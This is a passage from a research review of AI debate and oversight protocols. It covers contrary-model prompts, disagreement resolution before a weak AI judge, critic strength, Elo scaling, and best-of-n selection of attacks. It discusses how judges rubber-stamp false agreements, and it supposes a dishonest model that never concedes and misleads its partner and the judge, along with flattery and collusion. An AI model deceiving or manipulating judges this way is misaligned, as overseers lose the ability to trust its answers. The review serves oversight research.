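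Part of that improvement came from undoing the damage the contrary model had caused. But having a model agree by default and object occasionally also seems to have helped, since the tuned version beat the methods without debate too. The result may slightly overstate the benefit, because the 376 questions used to find a good setting came from the same dataset as the final test.

Other tests gave different results. Multi-Persona did better on the counter-intuitive arithmetic questions from Liang and colleagues when the contrary model disagreed more. The 90% setting also worked on medical questions with GPT-4, but not with Mixtral 8x7B, a model from another developer. An instruction tuned on one model and one kind of question may therefore be useless or harmful with others.

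### Why the best level depends on the first answer

As with forced objections before a judge, much depends on how often the opening answer is right. Let *p* be the share of questions on which it is right, *s* the share of those right answers that the debate spoils, and *c* the share of wrong answers that it corrects. The accuracy after debate is

*A* = *p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*c*.

Debate helps when (1 − *p*)*c* is larger than *ps*. Suppose a contrary model makes the group abandon 20% of its right answers and correct 20% of its wrong ones. If the opening answer is right 60% of the time, accuracy falls to 56%. If it is right only 26% of the time, as GPT-3.5 was on the original arithmetic questions, accuracy rises to about 36%, because the same amount of opposition has more mistakes to correct.

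The number of possible answers matters too. Smit and colleagues used a version of the arithmetic test with two options per question, on which GPT-3.5 alone scored at most 50%. Their medical questions had four options, and GPT-3.5 alone scored at most 60%. Suppose a model always rejects the opening answer, picks another option at random and persuades the other models to accept it. On the medical questions it would be right about 13% of the time, since the opening answer has to be wrong and the guess then has a one-in-three chance. On the arithmetic questions it would be right 50% of the time, the same as before. Because contradiction alone wouldn't lower arithmetic accuracy, any skill at noticing traps would raise it.

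Smit and colleagues offer a related explanation. The obvious answers to the arithmetic questions are wrong, so a model told to disagree strongly is more likely to bring up the right ones. The direction of the effect makes sense, but its size is uncertain because their version of the test had only 50 questions, each worth two percentage points.

This is a problem for using the method in supervision. Smit and colleagues found their 90% setting by checking the results against an answer key. A supervisor who cannot check the answers doesn't know how often the answers are right, and that rate changes during training as the defender improves. Still, a judge who is good at dismissing false objections can tolerate much more opposition than a pair of models that simply revise their answers.

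### Peacemakers and troublemakers

Smit and colleagues changed only the contrary model's instructions in their Multi-Persona experiments. Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) varied both sides' instructions in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*. They wrote eight prompts, ranging from "troublemaker", which tells a model to reason independently and be willing to disagree, to "peacemaker", which tells it to put harmony first even if that makes its answers less accurate. They ran every combination of these prompts with two copies of Qwen3-32B, two copies of Llama 3.3-70B, and one of each. The pairs answered questions from CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday reasoning, and 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder test of general knowledge.

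Pairs of very agreeable models tended to do worst. The largest gap between the best and worst combinations was 5.9 percentage points, for a mixed pair on MMLU-Pro. Yao and colleagues recommend combining a peacemaker with a troublemaker, which they say keeps some opposition in the debate but still lets the models reach an answer.

Their own results support this advice only in part. When Qwen debated Llama on CommonsenseQA, accuracy peaked with two troublemakers. The gains were also small, as these CommonsenseQA figures show.

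| | Two copies of Qwen | Qwen and Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Worst combination of prompts, no judge | 81.98% | 78.95% |
| No instruction about agreement, no judge | 83.62% | 81.00% |
| Best combination of prompts, no judge | 83.87% | 82.06% |
| No instruction about agreement, AI judge | 86.65% | 86.49% |

Qwen alone scored 85.50%, so even the best of dozens of combinations left a debating pair less accurate than one of its members working alone. The best figures are probably a little too high, because Yao and colleagues picked them after testing every combination on the same questions. Bad instructions seem to lower accuracy in these debates more than good ones can raise it.

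Adding an AI judge helped much more than adjusting the prompts. The judge, another copy of Qwen, read the debate and had to choose one debater's answer. Some of the benefit may come simply from having a tiebreaker, since two models that still disagree at the end have no majority. When Yao and colleagues gave the judge the same range of instructions, from independent to agreeable, accuracy barely changed.

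Yao and colleagues also tracked debates in which the models started out disagreeing and at least one of them was right. They call it a collapse if such a debate fails to end in agreement on the right answer. On CommonsenseQA, 80% to 86% of these debates collapsed when pairs debated without a judge. With an AI judge, the wrong answer won in 36% to 41% of cases. A judge who picked one of two debaters at random, when one of them is right, would be wrong half the time, so these judges did only somewhat better than chance on the questions where debate is supposed to help most.

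Yao and colleagues had GPT-5-mini rate how sycophantic each model was, meaning how far it echoed the others without reasoning for itself. Models with higher ratings tended to abandon right answers more often, with a correlation of 0.902. However, the rating instructions list switching to match the other models without independent reasoning as a sign of sycophancy, so a model that changes its answer often is likely to get a high rating for that alone. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that sycophancy causes the switching.

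If a defender with the right answer gave in too easily in a debate protocol, the judge would lose an argument for that answer and might take the concession as proof that the critic was right. This is a reason to be careful about allowing concessions, although a defender that may never concede has to keep defending its mistakes.

### Do hostile instructions create disagreement?

A prompt can make a model sound more critical without making it disagree more. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, measured the two separately by recording how models replied to each other and whether they changed their answers. The debates covered 50 opinion questions from international surveys, such as which of four dangers poses the greatest threat to the world. These questions have no correct answer, so the experiment could not measure accuracy.

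Before each reply, the model received one of three prompts. The neutral one was the basic prompt alone. The friendly one added an instruction to seek common ground, and the hostile one added an instruction to stress-test each position and not to agree without a substantive reason. Each model then labelled its own reply as strong agreement, leaning agreement, leaning disagreement or strong disagreement with the message it was answering.

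Across all three instructions, models chose the strong disagreement label for only 9 of 7,797 replies. The table shows the other labels for debates between two models. The copies are all GPT-5.6 Terra, the related models are three versions of GPT-5.6, and the unrelated models are GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, which come from different developers.

| Models | Instruction | Strong agreement | Leaning agreement | Leaning disagreement |
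|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | Neutral | 87.3% | 0.3% | 12.3% |
| Copies | Hostile | 16.7% | 71.3% | 12.0% |
| Related | Neutral | 69.7% | 6.7% | 23.7% |
| Related | Hostile | 19.3% | 57.7% | 23.0% |
| Unrelated | Neutral | 66.7% | 12.0% | 21.0% |
| Unrelated | Hostile | 9.7% | 46.0% | 43.7% |

The hostile instruction raised the share of disagreement only among unrelated models, from 21.0% to 43.7%. Among copies and related models, it turned strong agreement into agreement with reservations.

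With the neutral instruction, models from different developers disagreed no more often than models from the same developer. They disagreed more only when the prompt asked for hostility. This may be because Qwen and Inkling follow such a prompt more literally than the GPT models do, not because models from different developers hold more varied views. Debates between copies of Qwen or copies of Inkling could have settled the question, but Qian didn't run any.

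The models' labels were fairly reliable. An AI rater from another developer, which saw neither the labels nor the instructions, chose the same level for 82% to 92% of the replies it read. It rated 7% to 21% of the "leaning disagreement" replies as strong disagreement, so the count of nine understates how sharply the models sometimes disagreed. The hostile instruction was also quite moderate, since it let the models agree whenever they had a good reason.

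Whatever the models wrote, they kept their original answer over the whole debate in 92% to 97% of comparisons. When a model switched, it had usually accepted an objection from the other side right before.

Qian then tested a much stronger instruction on the unrelated models, privately ordering one of them to oppose the other's central conclusion. Every reply given under this order expressed disagreement, and 26.7% did so strongly. The models that received these replies disagreed in 76.0% of their own answers, compared with 25.7% in ordinary debates. Yet they changed their chosen option in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% without the order.

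The instruction had a subtler effect on one of the models. Qian measured how strongly Qwen endorsed its own earlier statement on a scale from 1 to 7. The rating was 6.76 when neutral filler text replaced the other model's reply, 6.26 after an ordinary reply and 5.54 after a forced objection. So Qwen kept its answer but endorsed its earlier argument for it less strongly. Inkling's ratings barely changed.

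A strong enough instruction can therefore make models disagree in what they write, even if it doesn't change what they conclude. That may be enough for supervision, because a critic's job is to inform the judge, whether or not the defender is persuaded. But the extra objections help only if they point to real flaws, and opinion questions cannot show whether they do.

A model can still criticise another copy of itself. In the programming and puzzle debates of Elasky and colleagues, the defender and critic were the same model, and the critic caught many wrong answers. Those tasks had errors that a careful reader could find. On an opinion question, a copy with the same information has much less reason to disagree.

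### Different models instead of different instructions

If instructions mostly affect tone, using models that differ from each other is a more direct way to get disagreement. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) studied this with logic puzzles. Each puzzle has four to nine characters, and each character is a knight, who always tells the truth, a knave, who always lies, or a spy, who may do either. Three or four models read the characters' statements and proposed a role for each character, then discussed the characters one at a time and revised their answers. A majority vote decided each role, with GPT-5 breaking ties.

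The ability of the individual models mattered most. Among capable models, a mixed team of Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano did somewhat better than three copies of GPT-5 nano. Wu and colleagues describe this as a modest but consistent benefit of diversity, but some of it could come from the mixed team having better members. When every member was weak, changing the order or length of the debate hardly helped.

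When the models' first proposals had no clear majority, the final share of correct roles was about 8.5 percentage points higher, after adjustment for the proposals' accuracy and several other factors. This is a correlation, since Wu and colleagues didn't control which puzzles produced early disagreement. One plausible reason is that a split group has no wrong majority to sway the other models.

Wrong majorities were very hard to overturn. When they began a round in a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash ended with the right role 34.4% of the time and GPT-5 mini did so 30.0% of the time. For the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the figure was as low as 3.6%. Models that began in a right majority ended with the right role more than 97% of the time. A defender and a single critic can't form a majority, but a panel of critics could, and a judge might give too much weight to several critics who share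 a mistake.

Assigning different personas to copies of one model is a cheaper way to get variety. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Breaking Mental Set to Improve Reasoning through Diverse Multi-Agent Debate* that this often fails because models with different personas still reason in the same way. They instead vary the method of reasoning.

*Beyond Answer Sharing* (Bao, Du and colleagues, 2026) suggests that neither a general instruction to debate nor diverse reasoning methods do much by themselves. It compared four versions of a setup in which four copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B answered questions over five rounds. In the basic version, each copy saw all the others' answers and revised its own. The second version added a general instruction to debate. The third, called TrueMAD, kept that instruction and also had each copy write a separate message to every other copy about that copy's reasoning.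 The message could support, rebut or refine the reasoning, or ask a question. The fourth version used the diverse reasoning methods of Liu, Cao and colleagues without these messages.

| Average accuracy of the copies | Competition mathematics | Graduate-level science | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 29.8% | 54.1% | 77.9% |
| General instruction to debate | 30.4% | 55.3% | 78.0% |
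| Diverse reasoning methods | 30.3% | 56.1% | 77.8% |
| Messages to individual copies | 35.4% | 58.0% | 79.3% |

The general instruction added about 0.6 percentage points on average, and the individual messages added another 3.0. Having to address a particular piece of reasoning seems more useful than being told to argue. The messages also required extra computing, but Bao and colleagues report that tests controlling for the number of model calls support the same conclusion.

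They argue against fixed adversarial roles because these can lead models to attack sound reasoning. The comparison above doesn't test that claim, since none of its versions forced a model to oppose. But it does show that messages can improve answers when they are free to either support or criticise. Most debate protocols already give the critic a specific answer to examine, so they may have this benefit even with a mildly worded prompt. Protocols in which two sides try to settle their disagreement before the judge decides move even further away from required opposition.

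### Devil's advocates in human groups

Researchers have long studied whether, in human groups, a person playing a role can replace someone who really disagrees. One such role is the devil's advocate, who criticises a plan and its assumptions without proposing another. In dialectical inquiry, the criticism comes with a rival plan built on opposing assumptions. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of experiments, *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making*, found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than simply receiving an expert's recommendation. The evidence for dialectical inquiry was less clear.

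A devil's advocate is roughly like a critic examining a single answer, while dialectical inquiry is closer to a debate between two defenders with rival answers. The comparison is loose, because the people in Schwenk's studies were mostly making business decisions rather than checking whether an answer was correct. Still, it fits Elasky and Nakasako's finding that a judge can go badly wrong when two rival defenders are both mistaken.

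In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared groups in which one member sincerely held a minority view with groups that had a devil's advocate. They tested three versions of the devil's advocate, which differed in what the group knew about the advocate's own opinion. The groups with a sincere dissenter produced more solutions, and better ones, than the groups with any of the devil's advocates.

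These two findings are compatible because Schwenk compared a devil's advocate with no opposition, whereas Nemeth and colleagues compared one with real opposition. Together they suggest that people benefit from instructed criticism, but more from sincere criticism. This may be because groups more easily dismiss objections from someone who is only playing a part. However, Nemeth and colleagues measured how dissent affected group members' thinking, so their result doesn't show that real opposition would make an outside judge's verdicts more accurate.

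It is also unclear what sincerity would mean for an AI critic. The nearest equivalent is probably a model that reached a different answer before anyone asked it to argue. Adhikari and Lapata, for example, held debates only where two models already disagreed. Telling a critic to be hostile cannot create that kind of disagreement if both models would give the same answer. Qian suggests instead giving the critic information or tools that the defender lacks, so that it has independent grounds for objecting. Qian has not yet tested this, and a judge would still need some way to check what the critic found.

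## Should the two models settle their disagreement before the judge decides?

A judge who can't tell which side of an argument is right may do better to let the two models discuss their disagreement and then accept whatever they agree on. Experiments with weak AI judges support this. But in the largest test, the models settled on a wrong answer in more than a third of their agreements, even though one of them had started with the right answer, and the judge almost never objected.

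### From disagreement to a joint answer

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* bases its five-step procedure on human mediation, in which a mediator helps the parties reach agreement instead of ruling between them.

1. Two models answer a multiple-choice question separately and write out their reasoning.
2. If their answers differ, each model reads the other's reasoning and lists every point of conflict, such as a different number or an unstated assumption.
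3. For each conflict, the model decides whether its own argument or the other's is stronger, or declares a tie.
4. The model keeps or changes its answer, restates its reasoning and rates its confidence as low, medium or high.
5. The discussion stops when the answers match, or after five turns. An AI judge then learns whether the models agree and chooses the final answer. It may overrule them.

In one question, the models had to make 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each number exactly once, and pick the correct intermediate result from five options. Claude Sonnet 4 found (3 + 3/7) × 7 and chose 3/7. GPT-4o chose 6, with a calculation (3 × 7 + 3) that leaves out a 7 and never produces a 6. In the first turn, after reading each other's reasoning, GPT-4o switched to 3/7, while Claude dropped its correct solution as overly complex and switched to 6. In the second turn, they switched back. In the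 third, GPT-4o returned to 3/7, Claude kept that answer, and the judge approved it. If GPT-4o had kept its answer in the first turn, the discussion would have ended with both models wrong.

A discussion can therefore end with both models right (which the paper calls "truth consensus"), both wrong ("agreement trap"), or the two still divided after five turns ("disagreement collapse"). A debate with fixed positions always leaves the models divided, so the judge has to settle every dispute.

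### Did resolution beat debate?

The researchers tested the method on 620 cases in which two models had given different answers and exactly one was right. The questions came from three sets of expert-level problems. The model pairs were GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4 and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

| Average accuracy | GPT-4o and Claude | GLM and Kimi | Overall |
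|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Better model alone | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of models, judge and question set. But debate scored only about 50%, which a judge could get by tossing a coin, since one of the two answers was always right. Judges did better when they read the two models' arguments separately, in double consultancy. Gemma-3-4B also struggled in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, where it strongly favoured whichever side spoke first. The researchers averaged the results of both speaking orders, which puts a judge with a strong bias of this kind near 50%. Much of resolution's lead may therefore come from sparing these judges a task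 they could not do.

A supervisor who ignored the discussions and always took the answer of the better model in each pair (Claude or Kimi) would have been right 64.6% of the time, a harder baseline to beat, shown in the bottom row of the table. This strategy requires knowing which model is better, but a developer could often find out by testing both on questions with known answers.

To check whether resolution merely favours the stronger model, the researchers dropped questions at random until each model in a pair was right about half the time, so that always trusting the same model would score about 50%. Resolution averaged 59% across the 12 combinations, compared with 42% for debate, and scored higher in 11 of them. The discussions therefore carry some information about which answer is right, though resolution beat chance by a modest nine points.

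### Why models gave up right answers

The researchers recorded what each model did in every turn while the two still disagreed. Rearranging their figures shows how often a model gave up a right answer and how often a wrong one.

| | Gave up a right answer | Gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 49% |
| GLM-4.6 | 59% | 69% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 27% | 48% |

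Discussion helps only if models give up wrong answers more readily than right ones. GPT-4o switched almost every time, whether it had been right or wrong, so its agreement was little evidence that an answer was correct. Kimi was the best at giving up wrong answers while keeping right ones, which helps explain why its pair did better.

The worst results came when GPT-4o and Claude discussed Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from more than 100 subjects. Claude began with the right answer in 64% of these cases. After the discussions, judges were right in only 38%, close to GPT-4o's own 36%. Judges were right in 57% under double consultancy, which left Claude's original argument intact.

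The researchers attribute success to calibration, meaning that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. They converted high, medium and low confidence into probabilities of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, then measured the squared difference from the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average was between 0.07 and 0.14 when models ended a turn with a right answer, and between 0.41 and 0.55 when they ended with a wrong one. The researchers interpret this as good calibration when models move towards the truth and poor calibration when they move away from it. But a model that always reported high confidence would score 0.06 when right and 0.56 when wrong, close to the measured figures, so a simpler reading is that the models were confident most of the time. If so, their confidence would not have helped a judge notice a false agreement.

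### How good must a judge be to do without the agreement?

The paper gives a formula for the judge's accuracy after a discussion:

*A* ≈ (1 − *a*)*T* + (1 − *d*)*qD*

Here *T* is the share of discussions that end in agreement on the truth, *D* is the share that end in disagreement, and *q* is the chance that the judge picks the right side of a dispute. The two corrections are *a*, the chance that the judge rejects an agreed answer, and *d*, the chance that it picks neither side in a dispute. Both were close to zero in the experiments, so *A* ≈ *T* + *qD*.

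As an illustration, suppose 60% of discussions end in true agreement, 36% in false agreement and 4% in continued disagreement. Resolution then gives an accuracy of 0.60 + 0.04*q*. If the judge is equally good at settling disputes in a debate, debate gives *q*. Resolution wins when

0.60 + 0.04*q* > *q*, or *q* < 0.60 / 0.96 = 0.625.

This threshold of 62.5% is the share of agreements that are true, 60 out of 96. A judge who picks the right side 52% of the time gains ten points from resolution, but one who picks it 80% of the time loses almost 17, because the models agree on a wrong answer in 36% of cases.

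The experiments fit this pattern. In those with GPT-4o and Claude, the researchers added GPT-4 as a third judge and ranked the three by how well they did unaided on each set of questions. Resolution scored 6.3 points higher than debate with the weakest judge, but 3.7 and 2.8 points lower with the two stronger ones.

Human judges could fall on either side of the 62.5% threshold. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, they were right 59% of the time after a debate they could not check. Michael and colleagues' judges, who could rely on verified quotations, were right 84% of the time. Those experiments used other questions and debaters, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that results with weak AI judges are a poor guide to what people need. Nobody has yet reported testing disagreement resolution with human judges.

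The paper also proves that replacing the judge can change the accuracy of resolution only slightly. With 4% of discussions unresolved, two judges who treat agreements alike can differ by at most four percentage points. The measured difference was smaller, with GPT-4o-mini averaging 62.2% and Gemma 61.9%. This is reassuring if the available judge is poor, but a much better judge would also add almost nothing.

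By another theorem, resolution beats debate if the judge is weak enough and the models are well calibrated. Let *β* be the average squared error of a model's stated confidence in its final answer. A wrong answer held with at least 50% confidence has a squared error of at least 0.25, so at most a fraction 4*β* of final answers can be wrong with that much confidence. With two models, at least a fraction 1 − 8*β* of discussions then end in agreement on the true answer. The argument assumes that models abandon answers they consider unlikely.

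This guarantee is too weak to explain the results. It disappears once *β* reaches 0.125, and all four models' errors, averaged over right and wrong answers, were about twice that. Because all confidences recorded in the experiment were between 0.25 and 0.75, *β* could not have fallen below 0.0625 even for an ideal model, so the theorem could not have guaranteed more than 50%.

### How much supervision remains?

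With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the two models agreed in 607 of 619 completed discussions. The judge accepted 605 of these agreements, although its instructions required it to confirm that the shared reasoning was sound and allowed it to choose another answer. These counts and the judge's accuracy imply that at least 215 of the agreements were wrong and that the judge caught at most two of them.

If two models agree before seeing each other's work, their agreement gives a judge some evidence that the answer is correct, especially if they tend to make different mistakes. Agreement after a discussion is weaker evidence because one model may simply have given in. Once the models agree, the judge's task resembles consultancy, since neither model is arguing for another answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* bases acceptance of a single model's answer only on checks that the answer passes,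 each with a limited chance of letting a false claim through. A similar rule might make a judge's approval of an agreed answer stronger evidence that the answer is correct.

Elasky and colleagues suggest that, before using a debate protocol, developers check whether the judge will verify the critic's claims. A judge that accepts 605 of 607 agreements would probably fail this check. Human judges may be no more sceptical. Recchia and colleagues expect inappropriate deference to become more likely when evaluators believe that a system knows more than they do. They describe the ideal judge as one who starts neutral and doesn't know which answer the untrusted model favours. Telling the judge that both models favour the same answer does nearly the opposite.

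Another proposed benefit is that models that can't agree will at least make the remaining dispute clearer and easier to check. This could be the most useful part of the method for a supervisor, but only 12 discussions ended in disagreement, which is too few to tell.

### What if one of the models is dishonest?

Settling the disagreement first relies on both models sincerely looking for the right answer. Suppose a dishonest model never gives up its wrong answer, while its honest partner gives up right answers at the rates in the table above. Kimi would keep its right answer through one turn 73% of the time, but through five turns only 21% of the time (0.73⁵), so 79% of discussions would end in false agreement. With Claude as the honest partner, about 95% would. These estimates are probably too high, since a model that has resisted once is more likely to resist again. However, a model trained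 to mislead could be more persuasive than the partners in the experiment.

In a debate with fixed positions, an honest model must keep defending its answer, so the judge at least hears the argument for it. Opposed rewards also give each model a reason to expose the other's false claims. These are strong reasons to keep some opposition when developers don't trust the models, provided the judge can use what it hears.

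A commenter on *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about debates in which the critic chooses its own side, raised a related objection. The commenter argued that oversight research needs to test the adversarial setting, and that otherwise researchers are only "playing around with scaffolding methods", meaning the prompts and procedures around a model. The post's author agreed that these debates were not adversarial.

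Opposition doesn't guarantee honesty either. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) based on debate need more assumptions about training and deployment to connect success in debate with honesty. It adds that even honest debaters may reveal information in the transcript that they should have kept private.

The disagreement resolution paper acknowledges that false consensus could lead people to rely too much on AI answers, and it calls for safeguards against collusion and sophisticated manipulation. It also tests a mild form of manipulation. In some runs, one model was told to win its partner over quickly by making it feel validated, and in others it was told to put correctness before agreement. The final answer was right on 84 to 86 of 126 science questions, whichever instruction the model received. But the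 model told to flatter its partner still began with the answer it had reached honestly, so it could lead its partner towards the right answer as well as away from it.

They also defend using disagreements that arose naturally, which they think may better reflect how people will use such systems. They leave assigned positions and the use of the method in training to future work. Training could make false consensus worse. If developers rewarded models for agreements that the judge accepts, and the judge accepts nearly all agreements, the models would have little reason to find out which answer is right.

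### Cooperation without having to agree

Models can also cooperate while leaving their disagreement for the judge to settle. Chen, Niu and colleagues tested this in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025), using 420 responses written by GPT-4, about 62% of which contained an error. Two models first decided separately whether a response was flawed. If they disagreed, each defended its verdict but had to adopt the other's valid points, quote the requirements exactly, admit a possible weakness in its own argument and state its confidence. An AI judge then read the exchange and decided.

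They compared this collaborative protocol with competitive debate, in which each side tries to win, and with a consensus-seeking protocol, in which models revise their answers towards agreement. Their main measure was F2, which combines precision *P*, the share of flagged responses that really are flawed, with recall *R*, the share of flawed responses that the judge flags:

*F*2 = 5*PR* / (4*P* + *R*)

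F1 weights precision and recall equally, while F2 gives more weight to recall. The table averages the scores for six pairings of models and also includes a detector that flags every response regardless of its content.

| | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive debate | 55.2 | 52.7 |
| Consensus-seeking | 74.8 | 80.8 |
| Collaborative debate | 76.0 | 83.4 |
| Flagging every response | 76.8 | 89.2 |

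Judges let many more flawed responses through after competitive debates. But the scores can't show that cooperation helps a judge tell flawed responses from sound ones, because a protocol that only made the judge readier to report errors would also score higher. A judge that flagged every response would beat all three protocols on both measures.

Other results from Chen and colleagues are better evidence for cooperation. An independent rater checked the debaters' claims about responses on which the models had initially disagreed. Collaborative debates had the largest share of supported claims, and competitive debates had the largest share of contradicted claims. When GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1-70B debated competitively, the average F2 was 56 with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and 80 with Llama. When they collaborated, it was 86 with either judge, so competition seems to have lowered F2 most when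 the judge was easiest to mislead.

Competitive debate did worse partly because it made the two models argue opposite sides even when their first verdicts matched. The collaborative protocol skipped the debate in those cases. When Chen and colleagues let the competitive protocol skip them too, it improved but still did worse than the collaborative one in every pairing.

Chen and colleagues also prove that competitive debate is not guaranteed to improve the judge's decision. If the judge ignores everything the debaters write, the debaters have no reason to write anything informative, and if they write nothing informative, the judge is right to ignore them. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium. But the theorem compares the worst stable outcome of competition with the best stable outcome of cooperation, and it defines cooperating models as models that want to inform the judge. It therefore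 has little bearing on whether to trust models whose aims are unknown.

In these main tests, the judge was the same model as one of the debaters, so the tests poorly represent supervision by someone less capable. Chen and colleagues also tried a weaker judge, Mistral-7B, with two copies of GPT-4o-mini as the debaters. The average F2 was about 74 for collaborative debate and 53 for competitive debate, but a single copy of GPT-4o-mini scored 82 without a debate or judge.

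## Does a stronger critic help when nobody is being trained?

A debate also becomes more adversarial when the critic gets better at attacking. Researchers can add a critic, swap in a more capable one, or have the critic write many attacks and keep the one that most lowers the judge's opinion of the answer. In experiments with AI judges, adding a critic often helped, but selecting its most persuasive attacks made no detectable difference. A more capable critic seems to help only if it is better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and general ability doesn't guarantee that.

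Selecting the most persuasive attack changes which attack reaches the judge, but it doesn't make the critic better at finding errors. That attack may identify the real error, or it may be the one that misleads the judge most.

### When both debaters improve together

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) tested 13 models as both judges and debaters, from the small Llama 3.2-3B to the version of GPT-4o used in ChatGPT in early 2025. In each debate, two copies of one model defended opposite answers over three rounds, and the judge picked a side without seeing any source article. The debates used 20 questions from each of four datasets.

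Every model received two Elo ratings, one as a judge and one as a debater. A judge wins by choosing the right answer, and the debaters win if it chooses the wrong one. If the judge's rating is *J* and the debaters' rating is *D*, the judge should be right with probability

*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*D* − *J*)/400)).

When the judge and debaters have equal ratings, the judge is right half the time. A judge rated 100 points above the debaters is right 64% of the time. Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general capability, taken from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' responses.

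On questions about common misconceptions, long stories and logic, more capable models were better judges but no better at making a judge choose the wrong answer. On a set of yes-or-no questions, capability made little difference to a model's rating as a judge or as a debater. Both debaters became more capable together, so the flat debater ratings mean that a given judge was right about as often with strong debaters as with weak ones. Engels and colleagues expected this, because when one side becomes more skilled, so does its opponent.

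Reassuringly, more capable debaters didn't mislead the judge more often, but they didn't help it more often either. Earlier results were mixed. Khan's team found that more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, but Kenton and colleagues (2024) did not, and *Inference only debate experiments using math problems* largely replicated that negative result. That paper also reports some evidence that debaters win more often when the judge is a similar model, so a debater's high rating may partly reflect the judge's preferences.

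More capable judges may do better because they know more of the answers, rather than because of the debates. The ratings don't show how well each judge would have done alone. Engels and colleagues estimate that debate would succeed 51.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, when the debaters' general capability is 400 points above that of the first trusted judge. This estimate allows for intermediate models, each overseeing a stronger one. It is an extrapolation, because the 13 models span only 274 points.

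### Why a more capable model may not be a better critic

In the programming debates of Elasky and colleagues, general ability poorly predicted a critic's usefulness. The table shows how often debaters and judges solved the tasks on their own and how much a critic improved the judge's macro-F1.

| Debaters / judge | Solved by debater alone | Solved by judge alone | Difference in points | Change in macro-F1 with a critic |
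|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 8.5 | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | 8.7 | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | 13.2 | −0.2 |

The critic helped in the pairing with the smallest gap in solving ability and had no effect in the pairing with the largest. A critic needs to recognise wrong solutions, which is a different skill from solving the task.

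Upgrading the defender along with the critic can also make criticism harder. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues that found larger models were better critics but wrote answers that were harder to criticise. These effects could cancel out when the same model plays both roles, as in Elasky's pairings. Improving the critic while keeping the defender and judge unchanged would better isolate the critic's effect.

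### Selecting answers and attacks

In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, LessWrong, 2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment tested harsher criticism without changing the critic model. The group wanted to predict the effects of training using little compute, so it measured how often the defender's selected answer was right rather than how often the judge's verdict was right.

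For each question, the researchers built a tree of possible debates.

1. The defender writes 50 solutions.
2. The critic writes 50 critiques of each solution.
3. In debates with a rebuttal, the defender writes 20 replies to each critique.
4. The judge reads each resulting exchange and says in one word whether the solution is right. Its score is the probability it gives to "yes", divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

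This takes more than 52,000 debater responses per question and costs about $500. Once the tree exists, the researchers can strengthen the selection of solutions, critiques or rebuttals without generating new responses.

Suppose there are only two solutions, one right and one wrong, with two critiques of each, and the judge gives them the following scores.

| | Right solution | Wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
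| No critique | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| After the milder critique | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| After the harsher critique | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Average over both critiques | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Average with best-of-two critiques | 0.625 | 0.30 |

Best-of-two selection draws twice at random from the two options, with replacement, and keeps the better draw. It keeps the better option 75% of the time, since both draws give the worse option only a quarter of the time. In general, with *N* options ranked from worst to best, best-of-*n* selection keeps the option of rank *k* with probability (*k*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*k* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ.

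Without selection, the defender submits the right solution 50% of the time. If it selects the better of two solutions by the judge's score alone, its accuracy falls to 25%. With an ordinary critic, the defender compares the averages over both critiques, 0.65 and 0.45, and its accuracy rises to 75%.

When the critic also uses best-of-two selection, the harsher critique gets three-quarters of the weight. This widens the gap between the solutions, but accuracy stays at 75% because adding the critic had already put the right solution ahead.

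Other scores would change the result. If the wrong solution scored 0.95 and 0.45 after its critiques, it would win with an ordinary critic and lose with the harsher one. If a convincing but false critique cut the right solution's score to 0.05, and the milder critique left it at 0.95, harsher selection would make the wrong solution win.

The full procedure works backwards in the same way. The defender first selects rebuttals that raise the judge's score, then the critic selects critiques that lower it, and finally the defender selects the solution that scores best against those critiques. Khan and colleagues had used a simpler method that put a placeholder in the opponent's turn while selecting arguments.

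### The questions and models

The main experiments covered 28 questions. Ten were programming tasks from LiveCodeBench, and the rest were visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 and formal proofs from miniF2F. The proofs are in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Arcadia Alignment chose questions that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved in one to four of eight attempts, which left room for selection to improve its answers.

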